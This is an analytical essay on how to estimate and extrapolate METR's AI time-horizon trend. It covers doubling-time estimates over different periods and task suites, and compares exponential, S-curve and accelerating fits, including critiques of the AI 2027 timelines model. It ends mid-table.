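METR treats the human time for each task as exact. When ErnestScribbler dropped this assumption, the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

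The logarithm explains the difference. If every human time is k times too long, so is every horizon, and the line on the chart becomes

log2(k · h(t)) = log2 k + log2 h0 + t/T

If every measurement is too high by the same factor k, the whole line moves up by log2 k doublings, but its slope stays at 1/T, where T is the doubling time. For a factor of 2.3, the shift is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the latest rate.

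An error changes the slope of the trend line if it affects long tasks more than short ones. Suppose METR's human times are right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest. Then one of the roughly 16 doublings measured since GPT-2 isn't real, and the true doubling time is about 7% longer than the estimate. An estimate from only the last three doublings also includes the false one, so the true doubling time is 50% longer than that estimate. This kind of error therefore affects estimates of the recent rate much more than estimates of the long-run rate.

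Correcting for noise in the human times would tilt the line in this way, because Barry found that the noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. A different bias could make progress look too slow. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. The newest models' horizons are then too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data to do so.

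The reanalysis kept METR's tasks, so its 10% doesn't include the effect of choosing different ones. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes made the line since 2023 steeper. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a larger discrepancy between task sets, with a doubling time of about seven months on METR's own tasks but under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of real software tasks whose human times are estimates.

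## Choosing the period over which to measure the rate

METR's published doubling times for the time horizon range from about three months to about seven. METR used the same procedure for all of them, but applied it to different periods and, since January 2026, to different tasks.

### From points to a doubling time

The first step is to choose which models to include. METR normally includes only those with a longer horizon than every earlier model. For example, it leaves out Claude Opus 4, which came out a month after o3 with a shorter horizon (101 minutes against 121). METR dates each model by the day its developer first announced it publicly.

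METR then takes the logarithm of each horizon and fits a straight line by least squares, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. If y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and d is the release date, the slope is

b = Σ(d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(d − d̄)²

where d̄ and ȳ are the averages. With d in months, b is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is

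T = 1/b

Someone who uses natural logarithms needs (ln 2)/b instead.

Here are five frontier models with estimates on both METR's first task suite and the enlarged one of January 2026, as METR lists them:

| Model | Release | Horizon, first suite | Horizon, second suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min |
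| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min |

On the second suite, the line through these five models has a slope of 0.20 doublings per month, or a doubling time of 5.0 months. Without GPT-4, the doubling time is 4.0 months. GPT-4 has this much influence because the formula gives more weight to points far from the average date. GPT-4 came out 22 months before that date, while every other model came out within 11 months of it, so GPT-4 supplies about three quarters of the sum in the denominator.

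### METR's estimates

METR's own lines use more models:

| Period | Task suite | Frontier models | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 | First | 12 | 207 days (166–240) |
| 2019 to November 2025 | First | 17 | 196 days (162–223) |
| 2019 to November 2025 | Second, with first-suite values before 2023 | 14 | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | First | 14 | 165 days (129–211) |
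| Since 2023 | Second | 11 | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 models | First | – | 143 days |
| Since 2024 | First | – | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Second | – | 89 days |
| Update of November 2026 | New, longer tasks | – | About 3.6 months |

The 207-day and 143-day figures are from Kwa and colleagues, and the last row is from Kinniment and colleagues. The other figures are from January 2026.

A doubling time is hard to interpret without the period over which it was measured. Newsroom America, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original paper's main estimate was seven months. Four months is closer to what METR later found for models released since 2023.

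METR describes the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the rate of progress, which is its inverse, is 26% higher.

### Separating the period from the tasks

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also used fewer models than before, so a comparison of 165 with 131 days mixes a change of tasks with a change of models. The five models in the first table avoid this problem, because the same models appear on both suites:

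| Models in the fit | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.9 months | 5.0 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.1 months | 4.0 months |

The rows differ in the period covered, and the columns differ in the tasks (and slightly in the software that runs them). For these models, dropping GPT-4 shortens the doubling time by at least a month on either suite. Switching to the new suite shortens it by almost a month if GPT-4 is included and hardly at all if it isn't, because GPT-4's horizon is the only one that fell on the new tasks. In METR's fuller data, the change of tasks does affect the measured rate of recent growth, since the estimated doubling time for the period from 2024 on fell from 109 to 89 days.

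The new estimate of 131 days is inside the first suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak reassurance, because the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share 155 tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend.

The estimate for the whole period since 2019 barely moved, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones. GPT-4's lower value makes the line shallower before 2023 and steeper afterwards, and the two changes cancel out. The long-run average can therefore stay nearly the same when the recent rate changes a lot.

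### Two releases, ten weeks apart

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the first suite. Two and a half months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is a 2.5-fold increase, or 1.32 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 1.9 months. Nine more months at that rate would add 4.7 doublings and bring the horizon to about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, by November 2026. METR's figure for that month was up to 27 hours.

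The two starting values come from different task suites. With METR's re-estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 2.1 months and the forecast falls to about 220 hours. But METR made that re-estimate before it corrected a mistake in its fitting software in March. If we pair it with the Opus 4.6 figure from before the correction, 14 and a half hours, the doubling time is 1.7 months and the forecast is about 530 hours. Small revisions to the two values more than double the forecast, because extending ten weeks of growth by nine months raises the ratio between them to the power 3.6.

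A forecaster in November 2025 could have started from 5 hours 20 minutes and used any of METR's estimates for the following year:

| Basis of the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 197 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, first suite | 165 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2023, second suite | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024, first suite | 109 days | 54 hours |
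| Since 2024, second suite | 89 days | 93 hours |

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. After Opus 4.6, she thought these numbers were much too low and guessed over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and she also had other evidence, such as agents writing a C compiler.

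The 27 hours were measured on new tasks, so they can't be compared cleanly with the January forecast, though they appear to support it. Working back from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling gives 2 hours 40 minutes in November 2025, half of what METR measured for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. Perhaps the new suite gives the same model a shorter horizon. If it halves every horizon, the best models of November 2026 would have reached about 54 hours on the old suite, still far below 320. Growth may also have been slower than one doubling every 3.6 months over that year. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same models on both suites.

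### Why a short, steep stretch misleads

Successive frontier models in the first table, on the second suite, imply these doubling times:

| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 1.7 months |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1 months |

A reader who looked only at the latest pair of data points would have concluded in April 2025 that progress was accelerating sharply, in November that it was slowing sharply, and in February that it was accelerating sharply again. A steady rate with some noise could produce all four numbers.

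To see how much noise to expect, suppose the true doubling time is four months, a frontier model comes out every three months, and each measured horizon typically misses the trend by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is

0.5 / √Σ(d − d̄)²

and two standard errors either side of the true rate give these ranges:

| Length of period | Models | Estimated doubling time |
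|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 2.1 to 70 months |
| 1 year | 5 | 2.8 to 6.9 months |
| 2 years | 9 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |
| 3 years | 13 | 3.6 to 4.4 months |

A longer period helps in estimating the rate because it includes more models and spreads them over more time. In METR's data, part of the error in measured time horizons is common across models. This common error moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

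Choosing the period after seeing the data makes the error larger. A series of 11 models has ten successive pairs, and under the same assumptions the fastest pair will typically show about 1.8 doublings in three months. That implies a doubling time of 1.6 months when the true one is four. People can select the fastest pair without meaning to, because a big jump prompts them to redo the extrapolation.

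The measured rate also depends on when models are released and which ones METR tests. An ordinary regression counts every model equally, so a few months with many releases have more influence than a quiet year. A new record may appear two weeks or six months after the last one, depending on when companies are ready to publish. METR doesn't test every model, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. In summer 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A missing model can make the next measured one look like a bigger leap than it was.

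A one-off jump can look like a faster rate even over a couple of years. If horizons jump by J doublings halfway through a period of L years, and models are released at regular intervals, the fitted slope rises by about 1.5 · J/L doublings per year. Suppose horizons normally double every six months, but there is one extra doubling in the middle of a two-year period. The fitted slope is then 2.75 doublings a year instead of 2, a doubling time of 4.4 months, although growth before and after the jump was no faster than usual.

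This may be part of why estimates for single years gave longer doubling times than the combined estimate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Five months later, METR fitted a line through all frontier models since 2024 and got 109 days on the first suite. Models released after August, including Opus 4.5, also contributed to the difference.

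### Why the longest period misleads

If the rate has changed, a long regression takes years to reflect it. Suppose the doubling time changes once, and the new rate has applied for a share u of the whole period. With evenly spaced models, the weight of the new rate in the fitted slope is

w = 3u² − 2u³

If horizons doubled every 7 months for four and a half years and then every 3.6 months for a year and a half, the faster period would make up a quarter of the data (u = 0.25), but its growth rate would get a weight of only 0.16 in the fit (w = 0.16). The fitted doubling time would be 6.1 months, close to the old 7. That fit would predict 3.9-fold growth over the next year, while growth at the new rate would be tenfold.

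The line would also end about 1.4 doublings below the latest models, so anyone who extrapolates from the line instead of from the best current model starts with a horizon 2.6 times too short. A recent model well above a long trend line can therefore be an early sign that the rate has changed. Kwa and colleagues saw such a sign in o3, which would have been unlikely to fall so far from the line if the old trend had still applied (p = 0.006). They wrote that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster. One model couldn't establish that, but METR's later estimates also suggest faster growth.

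### Testing for a change of pace

Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is no evidence of a break. One common test, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), charges a penalty for each extra number in the model. A line that bends once needs two extra numbers, the date of the bend and the new slope. By the BIC, the bend is worth including only if

RSS1/RSS2 > n^(2/n)

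where RSS1 and RSS2 are the sums of squared errors of the straight and the bent line, and n is the number of points. With 11 models, the bend has to reduce the squared error by at least 35%. With 40 models, 17% is enough.

A stricter test is to hide the later data and see which line predicts it better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures, using data from 2023 onward for its main comparison. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest models and predicted all the later ones, then repeated this, adding one more model to the fit each time. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months following each fit. For time horizons, the first fit used models up to January 2024.

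A single straight line predicted clearly worse than the alternatives on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were then improving two to three times as fast as the other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could show that progress had sped up but could not determine the new rate precisely.

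The researchers also checked that the result didn't depend on when companies released their models. In one version they drew straight lines between successive records and used the value for every day, so that months with many releases didn't count more than months with few. In another they used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also removed single models, or a tenth of the daily values, to see whether another curve would fit better. The speedup remained, though Epoch AI describes the removal check as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

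The fourth measure, an index from the second version of WeirdML, didn't speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

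The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies train their models intensively. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up in other kinds of work. They could also share an artefact from the many reasoning tests that appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Their agreement does, however, make an error specific to METR's method less likely.

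For example, the nearly flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time could exaggerate growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025. It can't explain the growth after that. Horizons doubled every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, both above the flat region. The ECI doesn't use human times, so the flat region doesn't affect it.

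ECI scores give another rough check on the current rate. They rose by 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and by 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, it doubled every 3.5 months in the first period and every 3.1 months in the second. Each rate is calculated from only two models, but the gaps of 14 and 15 months make these rates much more reliable than one measured over the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The mix of tests also affects the result. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, a difference of more than one doubling at 5 points per doubling.

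METR's study of Anthropic points to a possible second speedup in late 2025. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the speedup at 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own capability index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's broader range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which was already fast by historical standards.

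Public measures show much less of this second change. The ECI's rate rose by about an eighth after GPT-5, and METR's November 2026 estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is the same as its estimate for the period since 2024 on the first suite. One company can speed up more than the frontier as a whole if it starts behind its rivals and overtakes them. Until the public measures show a similar speedup, a forecast for the whole field shouldn't assume that the doubling time has halved again.

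### Reporting and weighting several periods

A reasonable rule is to report three rates: one for the longest period with comparable data, one for the period since the last change of pace that appears on more than one measure, and one for the most recent year. Each rate needs its dates, number of models, task suite and uncertainty interval. If the most recent rate rests on fewer than about five models, it is better treated as a reason to re-examine the trend than as a forecast.

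When combining a long-run rate with a recent one, it is better to convert both to doublings per year before averaging. The average of doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months is 5.3 months, but averaging the two rates gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. Over two years, the first implies 23-fold growth and the second 33-fold.

The weights depend on how precise each estimate is and how much the pace tends to change. Let sL and sR be the standard errors of the long-run and recent rates, and let c be the typical difference between the long-run rate and the current one. A rough weight for the recent rate is

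w = (sL² + c²) / (sL² + c² + sR²)

METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. These are rates of 1.9 and 2.8 doublings a year, with standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.29. Someone who expects the pace to change little, with c at 0.2 doublings a year, would give the recent rate a weight of 43% and get a combined doubling time of 161 days. With c at 1, the weight is 92% and the doubling time is 134 days. If the recent rate is instead measured from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone, and each horizon is off by half a doubling, sR is about 3.4 doublings a year, so that rate gets a weight of only 8% even with c at 1.

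The formula ignores that both estimates use the same models from 2023 on, and nobody can measure c well from one or two changes of pace. Epoch AI's results suggest a value nearer 1 than 0.2, at least for programming and mathematics, which favours the rate since 2023 or 2024 over the rate since 2019. A forecaster who has good evidence that an old rate no longer applies should drop it, because averaging it in will make the forecast too slow. Publishing three rates lets advocates quote whichever suits them. Fixing the periods and weights before the next model comes out at least prevents forecasters from choosing them to fit its score.

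## Choosing a straight line, a levelling-off curve or an accelerating one

A forecaster who has chosen a period must also choose the shape of the curve. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line. An S-curve starts straight, then flattens towards a maximum. Faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, bends upwards. All three can fit the same past data about equally well, but their forecasts can differ by a factor of thousands within a few years.

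### Why early data can't show a ceiling

The simplest S-curve has the formula

h(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/K)

where E(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T) is ordinary exponential growth and K is the ceiling. When E is 1% of K, the S-curve is only 1% below the exponential. When E is 10% of K, it is 9% below. The curve rises most steeply when E equals K, and its height is then half the ceiling.

Suppose three models come out at equal intervals, with time horizons of 1 hour, 2 hours and c hours. Exactly one curve of this kind passes through all three points, and its ceiling in hours is

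K = 4/(4 − c)

| Third measurement | Ceiling | Forecast three intervals later |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| 3.8 hours | 20 hours | 14 hours |
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours | 19 hours |
| 4.0 hours | None | 32 hours |
| 4.1 hours | None | 90 hours |

Changing the last measurement by six minutes can change the fitted curve from one that levels off at 40 hours to one that never levels off. With 4.1 hours, the formula gives a negative K, and the curve reaches infinity about three and a half intervals after the third model. METR's estimates for individual models are often off by a factor of two, so three such points can't be used to estimate the ceiling. More points help, but not much until the curve has clearly begun to bend.

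### An S-curve fitted in minutes

In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the 50% horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, so if it is right, growth was already slowing when they published. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

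That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures error in minutes. Ge and the Bastanis fitted their curve to minimise the squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimise the error in the logarithms. An exponential fitted to the same 15 horizons in minutes has an error of about 95, so more than three quarters of the gap comes from the method of fitting. The S-curve still fits better in minutes, though it has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two.

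Fitting in minutes also gives the early models almost no influence on the curve. An S-curve with a ceiling of 210 minutes, an early doubling time of three months and its steepest point on 6 June 2025 has nearly the same squared error as theirs (28). It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of 0.0002 seconds, while METR measured 2 seconds. These errors are tiny in minutes, but they are 4 and 13 doublings on a logarithmic axis.

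It is better to fit the logarithms of the horizons, because the errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. A 30% error is about 40 minutes for GPT-5 and half a second for GPT-2. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last half-dozen models, whose errors in minutes are the largest. An S-curve on a logarithmic axis can only bend down, and METR's 15 points bend slightly up, so the S-curve that best fits the logarithms is a straight line, with its ceiling infinitely high. This explains how METR could report a steepest point far in the future when Ge and colleagues found one in the past.

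Their second model is more interesting. It treats capability as a product of two technologies, the base model and the ability to reason:

h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

Here b and r are S-curves over time, γ1 and γ2 are constants, and r applies only to models trained to reason. The base model's curve was steepest on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was expected to be steepest on 6 June 2026. The product stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

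The three researchers also proved that if several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, the product first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. A long exponential could therefore be a series of technologies that each levelled off. If so, whether it continues depends on whether another technology arrives, a question the researchers left to people who know the field.

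### What later models did to the forecast

An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the steepest point. Their curve is steepest in early June 2025, between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, at a little over 100 minutes, so it levels off at about three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in their data, and METR had put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate alone didn't refute the curve, because its confidence interval, which a commenter quotes under *How to game the METR plot*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February with an estimate of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval Cotra reports, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. But METR measured Opus 4.6 on its enlarged task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% too gives 5.4 hours, less than half the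 estimate for Opus 4.6. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on newer tasks.

The product of two S-curves was also too low. The reasoning component could at most double after reaching its steepest point in June 2026. METR's long-run line, which the product had followed until July, was also well below the 2026 models.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast, and acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They also warned that comparing squared errors across differently fitted curves was unfair, and said that the assumption of multiplying technologies needed much more work. But their abstract states that the data do "not support exponential growth", which is stronger than those caveats allow. The version for the 2026 International Conference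 on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In it, they still describe their goal as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call for better ways to evaluate forecasts. The poor performance of their own forecast supports that call.

### Levelling off, forecast too early

Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone happens to be analysing it.

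One of Alexander's examples is solar power. The International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook repeatedly projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. Similarly, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline in some countries' birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling at the old pace. Alexander writes that the decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025 but continues in Colombia and Chile. Alexander gives first place in this "Hall of Fame" to the S-curve of Ge and colleagues, which is a little unfair because they presented it as a plausible alternative, not as the most likely future.

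These examples show that experts can make the same premature forecast for years. But Alexander picked them because they were wrong, so they aren't evidence of how often forecasts of levelling off are wrong.

Alexander also gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that stopped. It rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each taking over as the last approached its limits. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. The product of S-curves describes this pattern. An engineer and an economist could have predicted the stop from physical limits and costs, without fitting a curve to the records.

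A forecast of slower growth can be reasonable when it gives a cause and a date. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then, but the forecast runs through the end of 2027.

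### Does a trend last as long again?

For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which says to expect it to last about as long as it has lasted already. The argument is that a person who comes across a process at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before its end. If the trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is

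P = a/(a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and seven more years is the median. (Alexander says "on average", but under this formula the average is infinite.)

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander introduces the rule as a way to forecast when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. METR's trend last changed around the start of 2024, so it was about 2.4 years old when Alexander wrote. That makes the chance of another change within two years 45%, twice the earlier figure. The rule also doesn't indicate whether the next change will be a speed-up or a slowdown, and the 2024 change was a speed-up.

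We can test the rule on trends that have ended. Its median forecast is too short during the first half of any trend's life and too long during the second half. The airspeed record rose from the first powered flight in 1903 until 1976. In 1976 the rule would have given a 97% chance that the record would keep rising for at least two more years, but it has now stood for 50. In the AI data, one trend began in 2019 with a doubling every seven months. Someone applying the rule at the end of 2023 would have expected that pace to last about five more years, but it changed almost immediately.

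So the rule works on average only if people apply it at random moments. They usually ask how long a trend will last when something suggests it might change, so they know more than the rule assumes. The rule is still useful against the claim that growth must level off soon because nothing grows forever. It gives a seven-year-old trend only a one in eight chance of ending within the next year, and anyone who expects an earlier end than the rule implies should be able to give a reason.

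### Doublings that get shorter

Curves that accelerate need as much scrutiny. "Faster than exponential" covers infinitely many shapes, and one popular shape reaches infinity on a fixed date.

Suppose the first doubling takes T0 and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for all the doublings together is

T0 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T0/(1 − 0.9) = 10 · T0

Infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first. With a general reduction α instead of 10%, the total is T0/α, and the horizon at time t is

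h(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

where H0 is the starting value. The exponent is negative, so h goes to infinity as the bracket approaches zero.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Alexander wrote the story, and the group's forecasters estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave the accelerating curve a probability of about 45%.

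| Doublings | 80% horizon | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter | Time at a steady 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 months | 45 months |
| 20 | 131 working years | 40 months | 90 months |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 44 months | 180 months |

The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 45 months. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Even if the models of 2025 had had a horizon of a nanosecond and the superhuman coder had required one of a trillion years, the curve would still have reached the required horizon before the end of 2029.

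The curve also made a large disagreement between the forecasters nearly irrelevant. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed an 80% horizon of six weeks, while Eli Lifland thought it needed ten years. titotal drew six curves that someone could argue for from METR's data, and read off when each would reach the two thresholds:

| Curve | Six weeks | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
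| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. In another comparison, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that were almost indistinguishable on the past data. One forecast an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

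Lifland and Jurkovic's other method began by fitting an S-curve to AI scores on RE-Bench. They assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, above the 1.5 they gave for the best human performance. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores were already close to their maximum. A ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched the best human. Lifland and Jurkovic had found that changing the ceiling had little effect, but they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25, all above human level. The simulation then used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement instead of the result of the S-curve fit.

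### The case for acceleration, and the revisions

There is a serious argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. If an AI can do everything skilled people can do, with at least 80% success, no task is too long for it and its 80% horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the doublings have to speed up first. *AI 2027*'s documentation notes that success may keep falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people, in which case the horizon stays finite. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means doing a task that would take a person an infinite amount of time.

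The forecasters also argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might need fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the 10% rule makes the later step about half as hard as the earlier one. titotal doubted this, because a year-long project needs years of experience and an AI has far fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from.

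Even if both arguments are right, they don't establish when acceleration begins or why each doubling should take 10% less time. METR considers the argument from infinite horizons good but says there is little data on how fast the acceleration would be. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, reports what happens in the group's later model when the rate of acceleration is changed so that doublings no longer get easier. The predicted date of superintelligence moves from July 2034 to after 2045 with the default settings, and from December 2027 to November 2034 with settings made to match a 2027 scenario.

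AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged a bug in the code that modelled AI speeding up research. The bug alone had made the median date nine months too early. AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, all the corrections moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A revision in the spring of 2025 had also treated the reduction in each successive doubling time as uncertain, where the original model fixed it at exactly 10%.

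AI Futures Project didn't abandon the accelerating curve. Lifland now thinks they should have given it more than 45%, though in a more careful form, in which horizons accelerate relative to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rather than simply over time. The two sides still disagree about whether to publish such a model at all. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little empirical support. AI Futures Project replies that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. AI Futures Project's position seems right to me only if the model's output shows how much it depends on the choice of curve, which the original headline dates did not.

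### How the accelerating curve has fared

In the version titotal plotted, *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve passes an 80% horizon of six weeks, or about 250 working hours, by mid-2026. If the best models of November 2026 have a slope like GPT-5's, their 80% horizon is about 5 hours. That version of the curve clearly rose too fast, though it included the bug.

Without any allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve did much better. Here it starts from 15 minutes in April 2025, beside two steady rates:

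| | Measured 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady 4.5 months | Steady 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 min | 28 min | 28 min | 22 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Just over 1 h | 1 h 18 min | 1 h 10 min | 40 min |
| Best public models, November 2026 | About 5 h | 10 h 30 min | 5 h | 1 h 43 min |

For the first ten months, the accelerating curve and the steady curve that doubles every 4.5 months were too close for any measurement to separate. In November they differed by a factor of two, and the steady curve was closer to the estimated 5 hours. A curve that doubles every seven months was furthest off. But the 5 hours was estimated from the 50% horizon, on new tasks, and could easily be off by a factor of two.

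Some 2025 comparisons of new AI models with the *AI 2027* forecast used the wrong curve. A chart on the scenario's website had a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%, and titotal found that the model hadn't produced the chart. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Two of the scenario's authors had plotted new AI models on versions of the chart, as weak evidence for their prediction.

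### Testing the curves on later models

A good fit to past data rarely settles the choice. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four shapes to METR's individual passes and fails. The shapes describe ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability is exponential growth in hours. All four fitted about equally well. These are the dates at which they reach two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals:

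| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
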